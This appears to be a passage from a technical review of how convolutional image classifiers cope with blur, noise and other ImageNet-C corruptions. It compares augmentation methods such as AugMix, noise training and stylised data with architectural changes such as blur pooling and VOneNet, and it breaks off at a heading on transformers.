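Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, began with VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier trained on ImageNet's mostly sharp photographs. They blurred the validation images with a disk-shaped filter to imitate an out-of-focus lens, a straight-line filter for steady motion, and a randomly curved filter for a shaking camera. They then fine-tuned the network by training it for three more passes through the training images, with various blurs added.

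The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the correct class was among the network's five best guesses. Strong defocus means a blur disk with a radius of 8 pixels.

| Tested on | No blur training | Sharp + strong defocus | Sharp + four strengths of defocus | Strong defocus only | Sharp + camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp images | 90.9 | 91.0 | 90.6 | 16.1 | 90.6 |
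| Strong defocus | 61.0 | 87.9 | 87.0 | 88.4 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 60.5 | 88.8 |
| Horizontal motion | 83.3 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 28.0 | 88.5 |

Fine-tuning on a mix of sharp and strongly defocused images recovered most of the accuracy lost to that blur, without reducing accuracy on sharp images. The sharp images were necessary because the network fine-tuned only on defocused images could hardly recognise sharp ones.

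This study found mixed results when networks trained on one type of blur were tested on others, although it is sometimes cited as evidence that such training fails. Training on camera shake helped with every blur in the table. Training on defocus helped with camera shake but lowered the score on horizontal motion by almost three points. Vasiljevic and colleagues explain that defocus removes fine detail in every direction, whereas straight motion removes it only along one line. Random shake paths run in many directions, which is probably why training on them helped with more types of blur.

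An alternative is to deblur the image before classifying it. Vasiljevic and colleagues gave a deblurring program the exact filter that caused the blur, which nobody would know in practice. The original network then reached 87.0% on a sample of the strongly defocused images, about the same as the network fine-tuned on several strengths of defocus. However, deblurring took about four minutes per image.

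Fine-tuning worked less well for segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. Under strong defocus, fine-tuning raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 23.1% to 43.0%, still far below the 68.2% that the fine-tuned network reached on sharp images. Blur smears the boundaries that the network has to locate, and training can't fully restore them.

### Networks against people

Human accuracy roughly indicates how much recognisable content a corrupted image still has. For *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) asked 15 people online to identify ten breeds of dog under Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur, with no time limit. They compared the participants with three networks fine-tuned on the matching distortion. Fine-tuning helped, but the networks stayed well below human accuracy. For *Can the early human visual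 system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam (2017) showed eight people easier pictures for a tenth of a second each. Here the fine-tuned networks came close to human accuracy at most distortion strengths and fell clearly short only at the highest.

By contrast, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* that each ResNet-50 network trained from scratch on one type of distortion beat human observers by a wide margin on that distortion. They grouped ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. People in a laboratory saw each distorted image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further visual processing.

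The amount of training data probably explains much of the disagreement. Dodge and Karam fine-tuned their networks on 250 images in one experiment and 200 in the other, while Geirhos and colleagues used about a fifth of ImageNet, or roughly 250,000 images.

The specialised networks were much worse at distortions they hadn't trained on. Geirhos and colleagues also trained two networks on eight distortions at once, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Each was still trained on the other kind of noise, which looks much the same to a person. Both networks handled all eight training distortions well, but they got only 11 to 14% of images right on the noise left out of their training. Guessing would give 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise gets more than 70%.

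The experiment used very strong distortions. The images with uniform noise were also greyscale and kept only 30% of their original contrast. The results show that a network can learn to handle one kind of noise without learning to handle a similar one, but they don't rule out transfer from milder noise.

*Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that networks fine-tuned on noisy images failed on blurred ones, and vice versa. It proposes combining several specialised networks, with another network that sets the weight of each for a given image. This can work when the developer can list the likely distortions, but none of the networks will be specialised for a distortion missing from that list.

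### Gaussian noise at the right strength

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that training on Gaussian noise can help with other corruptions if the noise has the right strength. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on batches in which half the images were clean and half had Gaussian noise. Noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.5, on pixel values from 0 to 1, worked best, and it is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C.

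Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. Because Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions, Rusak and colleagues separately report the average over the 12 types that aren't noise, which rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. The two averages imply that accuracy on the three noise types rose from about 27% to 59%. The training therefore also helped with other corruptions, but by about 5 points, compared with 32 on noise.

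They also tried choosing the noise strength at random from the five levels used in ImageNet-C, which matched the training noise more closely to the test. By the same calculation, accuracy on the noise types rose further, to about 65%, but the improvement transferred less well to the other 12 types, where accuracy was only 45.2%.

The result appears to conflict with the Inception experiment by Ford and colleagues, in which noise training lowered accuracy in fog and under altered contrast. Rusak and colleagues point out that Ford and colleagues used another architecture, trained it from scratch, added noise to every image and varied its strength between zero and a maximum. Any of these differences could matter. The two findings are also compatible in principle, because average accuracy over 12 corruptions can rise while accuracy on one or two of them falls.

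Rusak and colleagues chose the noise strength by its results on ImageNet-C itself, which somewhat inflates their scores. They tried only nine strengths, which limited how much they could overfit, but a developer facing an unknown corruption couldn't tune the noise this way.

Another of their experiments shows how much the benchmark's rules allow. Speckle noise, whose strength depends on the brightness of each pixel, is one of the benchmark's four tuning types, but it resembles the three noise types in the test. Training with speckle noise alone raised accuracy on ImageNet-C to 46.4%, higher than almost every earlier method in the comparison. (A more elaborate version, in which a second network learns the noise that confuses the classifier most, reached 51.1%.)

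### Noise in patches

Training with noise over the whole image can lower clean accuracy, partly because it discourages the network from using fine detail. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds Gaussian noise only inside a randomly placed square, so the rest of the image keeps its detail. The method becomes ordinary noise training when the square is large enough, and it comes close to Cutout, which blanks out a square and often improves clean accuracy, when the noise is very strong.

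On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet had 96.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, 94.1% when trained with noise over the whole image and 96.6% when trained with noise in patches. Compared with ordinary training, training with patch noise reduced corruption error by 20%, or by 14% when noise corruptions were excluded. Training with whole-image noise reduced it by 11%, or by less than 1% when noise corruptions were excluded.

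On ImageNet the benefit was smaller. ResNet-50's mCE fell from 75.3 to 71.4, or from 76.3 to 73.6 with the noise corruptions excluded. Its clean accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 76.0%, which is an exception to Gontijo Lopes and colleagues' general claim that the method improves both measures at once. A larger network, ResNet-200, improved more on corruptions and gained 0.1 points in clean accuracy.

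These experiments also help to explain the effect of JPEG compression that Ford and colleagues had noticed. Patch noise cut ResNet-50's mCE by about 5% on the published, lightly compressed files and by about 13% on uncompressed versions of 12 of the corruptions. With the noise types left out, the reduction was between 3% and 4% in both cases, so compression reduced the benefit on noise but left the transfer to other corruptions almost unchanged.

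Gontijo Lopes and colleagues chose the size and strength of the patches by accuracy under Gaussian noise, while requiring a minimum accuracy on clean images. They argue that this avoids overfitting to the benchmark. They did not tune on most of the benchmark's 15 corruptions, but Gaussian noise is one of them.

### Mixup

Mixup, which Hongyi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2017, blends pairs of training images together with their labels:

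$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If an image is 70% dog and 30% cat, the network should assign 70% probability to dog and 30% to cat. Unlike the neighbourhoods of Chapelle and colleagues, which keep the original label, mixup changes the label along with the image. The aim is to make the network's predictions vary smoothly between examples.

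*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) compared several augmentations on four architectures. Mixup cut the average error from 29.0% to 23.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 55.6% to 52.6% on CIFAR-100-C. Cutout and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, slightly raised the error on CIFAR-10-C. Mixing images can therefore help with corruptions, but the benefit depends on how they are mixed.

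Mixup also changed how well the networks' confidence matched their accuracy. Calibration error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 23.0% to 11.4%, but on clean images it rose from 5.7% to 13.9%. This is likely because training on blended labels makes a network less confident in general, which helps on corrupted images but makes it underconfident on clean ones.

### Stylized-ImageNet and the texture hypothesis

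Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2019 that ImageNet classifiers rely too much on texture. A network might recognise a cat more by its fur than by its outline, and noise or blur can destroy the fur texture while leaving the outline visible. To encourage the use of shape, they made Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of the data set with each photograph rendered in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The objects keep their shapes, but texture no longer indicates their class.

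A ResNet-50 trained on the ordinary and stylised images together had an mCE of 69.3, compared with 76.7 for ordinary training. When Rusak and colleagues tested the released model on clean images, its accuracy was 74.6%, 1.5 points below the ordinary network. In the comparison by Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, further fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet images raised clean accuracy to 76.7% but also raised mCE to 73.8, which reversed more than half of the improvement on corruptions.

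Hendrycks and colleagues retrained the method with a gentler style change and got an mCE of 73.3, compared with 69.3 in the original paper. Their ordinary ResNet-50 also had a higher mCE, 80.6 instead of 76.7, even though both ordinary networks had the same clean error of 23.9%. Comparing the scores directly across the two papers would therefore be misleading, since the method reduced mCE by nearly the same proportion in both, 9% in the retrained version and 10% in the original.

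The improvement doesn't prove the texture hypothesis, because changing an image's style also changes its colours and contrast, and a network might benefit from that variety without relying any more on shape. Results for individual corruptions don't settle the question. In the experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, stylised training cut the corruption error for snow from 86 to 74 and for pixelation from 77 to 64, but raised it for zoom blur from 80 to 82. Zoom blur removes a lot of texture, so if it left shape intact, the error should have fallen under the texture hypothesis. But it also smears outlines, so the increase doesn't refute the hypothesis.

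### How AugMix works

AugMix applies ordinary image operations in random combinations and then averages the results. A long chain of operations produces variety, but it can also make an image unrecognisable. Averaging several shorter chains keeps the variety while staying closer to the original. For each training image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Build three chains, each with one to three operations chosen at random, such as rotating, shifting or posterising (reducing the number of brightness levels). The strength of an operation is also random.
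2. Apply each chain separately to the original image.
3. Average the three results using random weights that sum to 1. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which in the default setting makes every combination of weights equally likely.
4. Blend this mixture with the original image, again in a random proportion. By default, every proportion from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

Take a pixel with an original brightness of 100, and suppose the three chains turn it into 120, 80 and 160. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixture is

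$$0.5\times120+0.3\times80+0.2\times160=116.$$

If the final image is 40% original and 60% mixture, the pixel ends up at $0.4\times100+0.6\times116=109.6$.

AugMix makes two altered copies of each image in this way and adds a consistency loss, a penalty for giving different predictions on different versions of the same input. Let $p_0$ be the network's predicted probabilities for the original, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ those for the copies. Their average is $M=(p_0+p_1+p_2)/3$, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

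$$\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2)=\tfrac13\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}[p\|M]=\sum_k p_k\ln(p_k/M_k)$ measures how far one set of probabilities $p$ is from the average $M$. The training loss is the usual classification loss on the original image plus $\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}$, where $\lambda$ (unrelated to the one in mixup) sets the strength of the penalty.

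For example, suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.6 on one copy and 0.3 on the other. The average probability is 0.6, the three KL terms are about 0.226, 0 and 0.184, and the divergence is their mean, about 0.137. It would be zero if all three predictions were the same. With three predictions it can't exceed $\ln 3$, about 1.10, so one badly distorted copy can't dominate the loss.

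In this loss, the label applies only to the original image. The network learns from the copies through a consistency penalty, which is lower when its predictions for the original and the copies are similar. The classification loss is still needed because a network that gave the same answer to every image would have no consistency penalty.

### Which part of AugMix does the work?

On ImageNet-C, AugMix cut ResNet-50's mCE by 15%, from 80.6 to 68.4. It also lowered the clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Rusak and colleagues tested the released model separately and measured an average accuracy of 48.3% on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training, which is also a 15% reduction in error.

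Hendrycks and colleagues separated the components of the method on the CIFAR test sets, using a Wide ResNet. The figures are error rates in percent:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| One random chain of operations | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One random chain, with consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Mixed chains, without consistency loss | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Full AugMix | 11.2 | 35.9 |

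Random operations alone account for 9.9 of the 15.7 points gained on CIFAR-10-C. Mixing adds 3.9 points without the consistency loss and 3.5 with it. The consistency loss adds 2.3 points without mixing and 1.9 with it, so the gain from using both is close to the sum of their separate gains. On CIFAR-100-C, the consistency loss helps more when combined with mixing, adding 3.9 points instead of 2.8.

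On ImageNet, a similar scheme of random operations without mixing or a consistency loss lowered mCE from 80.6 to 76.1, about a third of AugMix's total improvement. The CIFAR results suggest that random operations provide most of the benefit, but this may not hold for larger images.

More mixing doesn't always improve robustness. Adding mixup to AugMix raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 11.2% to 13.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the combination may produce images that no longer match their labels, such as a blend that looks like a third class.

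### DeepAugment, PixMix and PRIME

Later methods were designed to add variety that standard operations can't produce. DeepAugment passes a photograph through a network that outputs images and alters the signals inside that network, so the same scene comes out with unusual colours, smears or textures. In Yoo and Yoon's comparison, it helped on ImageNet-C but hardly on the smaller CIFAR images. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025), adding DeepAugment to AugMix raised accuracy modestly, from 86.6% to 88.7% on CIFAR-10-C and from 63.0% to 63.4% on CIFAR-100-C. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by two points.

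PixMix mixes training photographs with fractals and with feature visualisations, patterns that researchers generate to activate particular parts of a network. The added pictures have a lot of structure and don't belong to any class. Yoo and Yoon found that PixMix ranked second on ImageNet-C, behind DeepAugment.

PRIME, by Modas and colleagues (2021), replaces named operations with three general families: random filters, smooth random distortions of the image's geometry, and random changes to its colours. It then mixes the results, much as AugMix does. Modas and colleagues reported better accuracy on ImageNet-C than with AugMix. Using general families avoids a hand-picked list, but it doesn't guarantee that the test corruptions are new, because a random filter can turn out to be a blur.

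### Synthetic photographs in painted styles

Siedel and colleagues combined style transfer with synthetic training images. They mixed the real training data with a million images from a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. Such images tend to have convincing shapes but slightly wrong textures, and the team reasoned that style transfer could hide this flaw by replacing the textures.

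Their style transfer uses a network to convert both a content image and a painting into sets of features. If $c$ is one feature channel of the content image and $s$ is the same channel of the painting, the new channel is

$$\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The spatial pattern comes from the photograph, while the average level and spread come from the painting. A second network turns the features back into an image. The paintings came from a set of 1,000.

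The third component is TrivialAugment, which applies randomly selected standard operations. Siedel and colleagues measured the contribution of each component for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100-C and on TinyImageNet-C, the corrupted version of a reduced ImageNet. These are accuracies in percent, averaged over all corruptions in each set:

| Training | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.8 | 24.6 |
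| Synthetic images | 52.0 | 33.7 |
| Style transfer | 62.3 | 34.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 65.9 | 39.4 |
| Style transfer + TrivialAugment | 70.1 | 44.4 |
| All three | 71.6 | 48.0 |

On CIFAR-100-C, TrivialAugment alone gave 17 of the 23 points. Synthetic images added only 1.5 points once the other two were in place. On TinyImageNet-C, they added 3.6 points. The diffusion model used there was trained on ImageNet, so the classifier benefited indirectly from many photographs outside its own training set. Part of the gain may therefore come from the additional data, and an augmentation without access to that data would be at a disadvantage.

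To get their highest scores, Siedel and colleagues doubled the training time to 600 passes and, on the CIFAR sets, added noise and randomly erased image regions. Accuracy on the 15 standard corruptions reached 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C. For TinyImageNet-C, the paper's abstract gives 50.86% and its results table 50.15%. NoisyMix, a strong earlier method that combines AugMix with noise and a form of mixup, reached 92.8%, 72.8% and 41.3% with equally long training. The lead of about nine points on TinyImageNet-C is substantial. The lead on CIFAR-10-C is only 0.7 points and may not mean much, because the reported figures are the best of three runs.

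Some established techniques made the combination worse. Adding mixup and CutMix lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100-C and 2.7 on TinyImageNet-C, and also lowered clean accuracy. The consistency loss from AugMix raised accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10-C but lowered it by 0.8 on CIFAR-100-C and 2.9 on TinyImageNet-C, even though it tripled the number of images processed in training. An augmentation's benefit therefore depends on the rest of the training procedure, and gains reported in separate papers can't be added together.

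The most realistic images weren't necessarily the most useful either. The usual measure of realism for generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of their features with those of real photographs (lower is closer). On CIFAR-100, unstylised synthetic images had a distance of 3.3. Accuracy on clean and corrupted images was highest when 40 to 50% of the synthetic images were stylised, which raised the distance to between 9.6 and 13.1.

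### Cost and clean accuracy

Rusak and colleagues evaluated most of the ResNet-50 methods described above on the same ImageNet-C files, so their figures are easier to compare than scores from separate papers. The table gives accuracy in percent. The values for the three noise types are calculated from two averages in their paper and are accurate to about half a percentage point.

| Training | Clean images | Three noise types | Other 12 types |
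|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 27 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise, fixed strength | 75.9 | 59 | 47.1 |
| Gaussian noise, benchmark strengths | 76.1 | 65 | 45.2 |
| Patch Gaussian | 76.0 | 43 | 43.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 74.6 | 40 | 46.6 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 40 | 50.4 |

(The Patch Gaussian figures come from the paper by Gontijo Lopes and colleagues because they released no model.) Gaussian noise at a fixed strength scores higher overall than AugMix, 49.4% to 48.3%, but AugMix scores higher when the noise corruptions are excluded. The better choice depends on whether the application is likely to involve noisy images.

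None of these methods lowered clean accuracy much, and AugMix raised it by 1.4 points. Some of that gain may come from longer training, since Hendrycks and colleagues trained with AugMix for 180 passes through ImageNet, twice as many as Gontijo Lopes and colleagues used in their standard runs.

Adding noise takes almost no computing time. AugMix's image operations are also fast, but its consistency loss requires the network to process three versions of every image. Siedel and colleagues found that training with NoisyMix, which uses the same kind of loss, took 2.1 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 times as long on TinyImageNet. Training with their own style transfer took 2.7 and 2.6 times as long, not counting the time needed to generate the synthetic images, which they obtained ready-made. These methods slow only training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before.

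### Augmentations designed with the test in view

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to keep the test corruptions out of AugMix's training. They took its operations from an earlier augmentation method, AutoAugment, but removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout. They also used no noise or blur. This was more careful than the benchmark's rules required, but they excluded operations by name, and operations with different names can have similar effects. Rusak and colleagues observe that posterising, which AugMix kept, produces images that look much like JPEG-compressed ones.

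Averaging can also make training images resemble the test corruptions. When AugMix blends a photograph with shifted and rotated copies of itself, edges appear two or three times, slightly displaced, and fine contrast weakens. The result can look like motion blur or zoom blur, though none of the individual operations blurs the image. The scores on ImageNet-C are consistent with this. AugMix reduced corruption error most for contrast, from 79 to 58, and motion blur, from 84 to 66, but by only 7 points for brightness. The resemblance may not have caused the larger gains, but because it could have, they aren't clear evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions.

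Removing overlapping operations may have made little difference in some cases. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with AutoAugment after removing only its contrast operation and a separate colour-processing step, and mCE fell from 75.3 to 67.4. Hendrycks and colleagues used the longer list of exclusions and recorded a fall from 80.6 to 72.7, which is also about 10%. The training procedures differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the additional overlapping operations accounted for much of AutoAugment's benefit.

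Siedel and colleagues excluded the noise types used in the tests from their noise augmentation. However, much of their method's improvement comes from TrivialAugment, which normally includes changes in brightness and contrast, and both are test corruptions. Their scores show that the combination works on the benchmark, but not how much of the gain would remain on corruptions unlike any of its components.

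A method's design can also be tuned to the benchmark, even when the benchmark's corruptions are excluded from training. Researchers try many ideas and publish those that score well, and each choice of operation or strength may slightly favour the 15 familiar corruptions. A method chosen this way can be useful in fog or snow while its published score overstates how well it would handle new corruptions.

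Results for separate corruption types are therefore more informative than the average. The best evidence of transfer is a gain on a held-out corruption. Gaussian noise training comes fairly close, gaining about 5 points outside the noise types, although Rusak and colleagues tuned the noise strength on the test. In the opposite direction, AugMix raised accuracy on the three noise types from about 27% to 40% without adding random noise to the training images. It's hard to see how rotating, shifting and averaging images would imitate an independent random change to every pixel.

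## Experiments with network architecture

An architectural tactic changes the network but not the training images, so it can't help by exposing the network to a test corruption during training. Its designer may still have had particular corruptions in mind; a smoothing layer, for example, is well suited to noise. New architectures also tend to come with new augmentation, more data or more weights, any of which could explain a better score.

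### Downsampling and aliasing

ResNet, VGG and AlexNet are convolutional networks. They slide small filters across the image and record the responses in grids called feature maps. Every few layers they halve the height and width of these maps, which saves computation and lets later filters cover more of the image. The simplest way to do this is to keep only every second row and column.

If one row of a feature map has the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, keeping every second value, starting with the first, gives 0, 0, 0, 0. If the row shifts by one pixel, the same rule gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Fine stripes therefore become a flat dark area or a flat bright one, depending on a one-pixel shift. This is aliasing, in which detail too fine for the new grid shows up as a false coarse pattern. The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before sampling. A filter with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ turns every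 value in the row into 0.5, with or without the shift. This removes the stripes, which the smaller grid could not represent.

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, showed how to fit this remedy into modern networks, which often downsample by max-pooling (keeping the largest value in each small window). He split max-pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then sampling, and blurred the maxima before sampling them. For the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ordinary max-pooling over pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1 before a one-step shift and 1, 1, 1, 1 after it. With the blur, the results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which still differ, but by much less.

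Blur pooling was designed to make networks less sensitive to shifts, but it should also help with noise. Applying its three-value filter both horizontally and vertically cuts the standard deviation of independent pixel noise to 37.5% of its original value, because the squared weights sum to 0.375 in each direction. The filter leaves flat regions unchanged. Sampling without it does not reduce the noise.

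Zhang trained ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet with the standard schedule and filters of different lengths. The mCE fell from 76.4 to 73.7 with a three-value filter and to 73.4 with a five-value one. The average error on corrupted images fell by 2.5 points with the longer filter, while accuracy on clean images rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, so about a third of the improvement reflects a network that is better in general. Noise and pixelation improved most, as expected from the mechanism. Zhang also found gains on defocus and zoom blur, which the filter's effect on noise can't explain because these corruptions remove fine detail instead of adding it.

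Blurring before sampling doesn't eliminate aliasing in a real network. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, point out that the theory covers linear systems, but a network's nonlinear steps can create new fine detail after the blur. They found that networks with blur pooling were stable on images like those in training, but on unusual images a one-pixel shift still changed the top prediction up to 20% of the time. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) raises a similar theoretical objection, proposes a different filter, and proves that this filter is optimal for reconstructing the original signal.

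### Wavelet downsampling

A wavelet transform splits a signal into a coarse part and a detail part, each half as long as the original. The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, turns each pair of values $(a,b)$ into

$$\text{coarse}=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad \text{detail}=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

The Haar wavelet transform splits the row 0, 1, 0, 1 into a coarse part, which is 0.71 everywhere, and a detail part, which holds all of the alternation. *WaveCNet* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021) replaced the downsampling in several networks with wavelet transforms and discarded the detail. With the Haar wavelet on a two-dimensional map, this simply means averaging each block of four values and doubling the result.

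The experiments covered only the three noise types in ImageNet-C. With the best of ten wavelets for each network, the mCE over those three types fell from 88.97 to 80.38 for ResNet-18 and from 81.31 to 72.08 for ResNet-50. Picking the best wavelet inflates these gains, because it differed between networks with no obvious pattern. Averaged over all ten wavelets, ResNet-50's mCE was 77.3, an improvement of 4.0 points instead of 9.2. For VGG-16, seven of the ten wavelets made noise robustness worse.

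The longest of the asymmetric wavelets lowered ResNet-50's noise mCE to 79.78 even though it also lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points. This makes the ResNet result more convincing, because better general accuracy can't explain the drop in noise error.

The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. Li and colleagues attribute the benefit to discarding the noisy detail, and they compared their ResNet-18 with a version that keeps the detail as extra channels. Averaged over the six wavelets they tried in both, the noise mCE was nearly the same, at 81.8 without the detail and 82.3 with it. However, the version that keeps the detail also has 21.6 million weights instead of 11.7 million. An unmodified ResNet-34, with 21.8 million, scores 83.1. The comparison therefore can't show whether the extra size made up for the retained noise or the noise never mattered much.

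### Learnable sparse transforms

In *LST-Net*, Li, Wang and colleagues let the network learn a transform instead of using a wavelet's fixed filters. The transform starts as the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses to separate coarse from fine patterns. For each 3-by-3 patch, the layer computes four coefficients instead of nine, and at the start of training these are the coarsest ones. A second transform reduces repetition between channels, and a third combines the results into the required number of outputs.

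The idea is that useful image structure ends up in a few large values, while noise is spread over many small ones. The network can then suppress the small values by soft thresholding:

$$y=\begin{cases}\operatorname{sign}(x)\,(|x|-\tau), & |x|\ge\tau\\ 0, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

ResNet-50's mCE fell from 77.01 to 70.54. These figures match an average over 19 corruption types, including the four intended for tuning, but the gain is almost the same on the 15 standard types. The score without thresholding was 70.85, so thresholding accounts for only 0.31 of the 6.47 points. That isn't surprising, because the threshold $\tau$ was 0.0001, which would reduce a value of 0.5 to 0.4999.

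The transform itself seems to have more effect, though how much depends on the network's depth. Converted back into error rates, the 50-layer network's mCE improvement is about 5 points, while its clean error fell by only 1.1 points, from 23.85% to 22.78%. The 18-layer network improved by about 4 points on corrupted images and 3.7 on clean ones, so nearly all of its improvement could be general accuracy. CBAM, another module in the same comparison, was designed to raise ordinary accuracy by reweighting channels and image regions, yet it lowered the 50-layer network's mCE to 72.56, a reduction more than two thirds as large as the sparse transform's. With 18 layers, CBAM's improvement was only 0.3 points.

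### A simulated visual cortex

VOneNet replaces the first layers of a convolutional network with a model of V1, the first area of the brain's cortex to process visual signals. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, called this front end the VOneBlock. It has three stages:

1. Filters. Each is a Gabor filter, a small patch of stripes that fades out from the centre and responds to edges of one orientation and width. Training doesn't change them. As *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) explains, the VOneBlock draws their orientations, widths and sizes at random from distributions measured in real neurons.
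2. Nonlinearity. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which pass on positive responses and set negative ones to zero. The others imitate complex cells, which square and add the outputs of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. Since $\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta=1$, the sum stays the same when a matching stripe pattern slides sideways.
3. Noise. The block adds random noise to each response, with a variance equal to the response, as *Perception of visual noise patterns depends on correlations produced in V1* describes. A response of 4 gets noise with a standard deviation of 2, and a response of 100 gets noise with a standard deviation of 10.

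An ordinary network sits on top and learns from the block's output in the usual way.

For a ResNet-50 with this front end, average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 38.8% to 40.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.7%. The gap between the two narrowed from 36.8 to 31.7 points, mostly because of the loss on clean images. The paper's gains against adversarial attacks were much larger, so VOneNet's reputation for robustness rests mainly on those rather than on its performance under non-adversarial corruptions.

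Dapello and colleagues ran ablations, removing or altering one component at a time, and concluded that all the components work together to improve robustness. A later paper, *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023), supports part of this for corruptions. When the filter settings were drawn uniformly instead of from the biological distributions, robustness to corruptions on TinyImageNet fell by 8.72% in relative terms. The Gabor filters' mix of widths and orientations therefore matters, as well as their presence.

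The noise stage makes it harder to separate architecture from augmentation. Training a network with random noise after its first stage is close to the noise training described earlier, except that the noise enters a little later. Crediting the biological filters therefore requires a comparison with an ordinary first layer that receives the same noise. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* gives a reason for caution about combining the two kinds of tactic. The study tested a VOneBlock in front of an AlexNet trained on blurred images. This was expected to improve recognition of images with some of their fine or coarse detail filtered out, but there was almost no change.

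### Damping, noise and compression across the whole network

Some researchers treat the depth of a network as time. Each block in a ResNet adds a correction to the current features, $h_{k+1}=h_k+f(h_k)$. As the corrections become smaller and more numerous, this update approaches a differential equation, $dh/dt=f(h)$. A model defined by such an equation is called a neural differential equation, and researchers can use the mathematics of differential equations to study whether a disturbance grows or shrinks as it passes through the model.

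In the simplest case, with one feature and a slope $a$ of $f$, a small disturbance $\delta_0$ at the input grows to $\delta_0e^{at}$. A damping term changes the equation to $dh/dt=f(h)-\lambda h$ and the disturbance to $\delta_0e^{(a-\lambda)t}$. With $a=1$ and $t=1$, the disturbance grows by a factor of 2.7 without damping but shrinks to 0.61 of its original size with $\lambda=1.5$.

Random noise can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural SDE*, propose adding random terms to the equation to stabilise it. If the noise is proportional to the feature, with strength $\sigma$, the disturbance becomes

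$$\delta(t)=\delta_0\exp\!\big((a-\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2})\,t+\sigma B_t\big),$$

where $B_t$ is a random walk with mean zero. For $a=0.5$, $\sigma=1.2$ and $t=1$, the typical (median) disturbance shrinks to 0.80 of its starting size. The *average* disturbance still grows by a factor of 1.65, because a few unlucky runs amplify it a great deal. The formula also assumes that the clean and the corrupted image receive identical noise, which they won't in practice unless somebody arranges it.

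The larger difficulty is that damping shrinks useful differences between images, such as those between two similar breeds of dog, along with the effects of fog. The tactic therefore works only if training produces dynamics that reduce the effects of corruption more than the differences between classes. The stability analysis also covers only small disturbances, which excludes heavy fog.

Compression changes the whole network by removing connections or storing the weights with less precision. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer et al., 2021) compared several compression methods and found that the effect on robustness depends on how a method removes connections. Conventional pruning, which removes small weights from a trained network and then trains the rest further, tended to reduce robustness. "Lottery ticket" methods, which look for a small subnetwork that trains well from its initial or early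 weights, could produce networks with similar clean accuracy and equal or better accuracy under corruption. Networks of the same size differed in robustness, so having fewer weights can't by itself explain the gain.

### Transformers against convolutional networks

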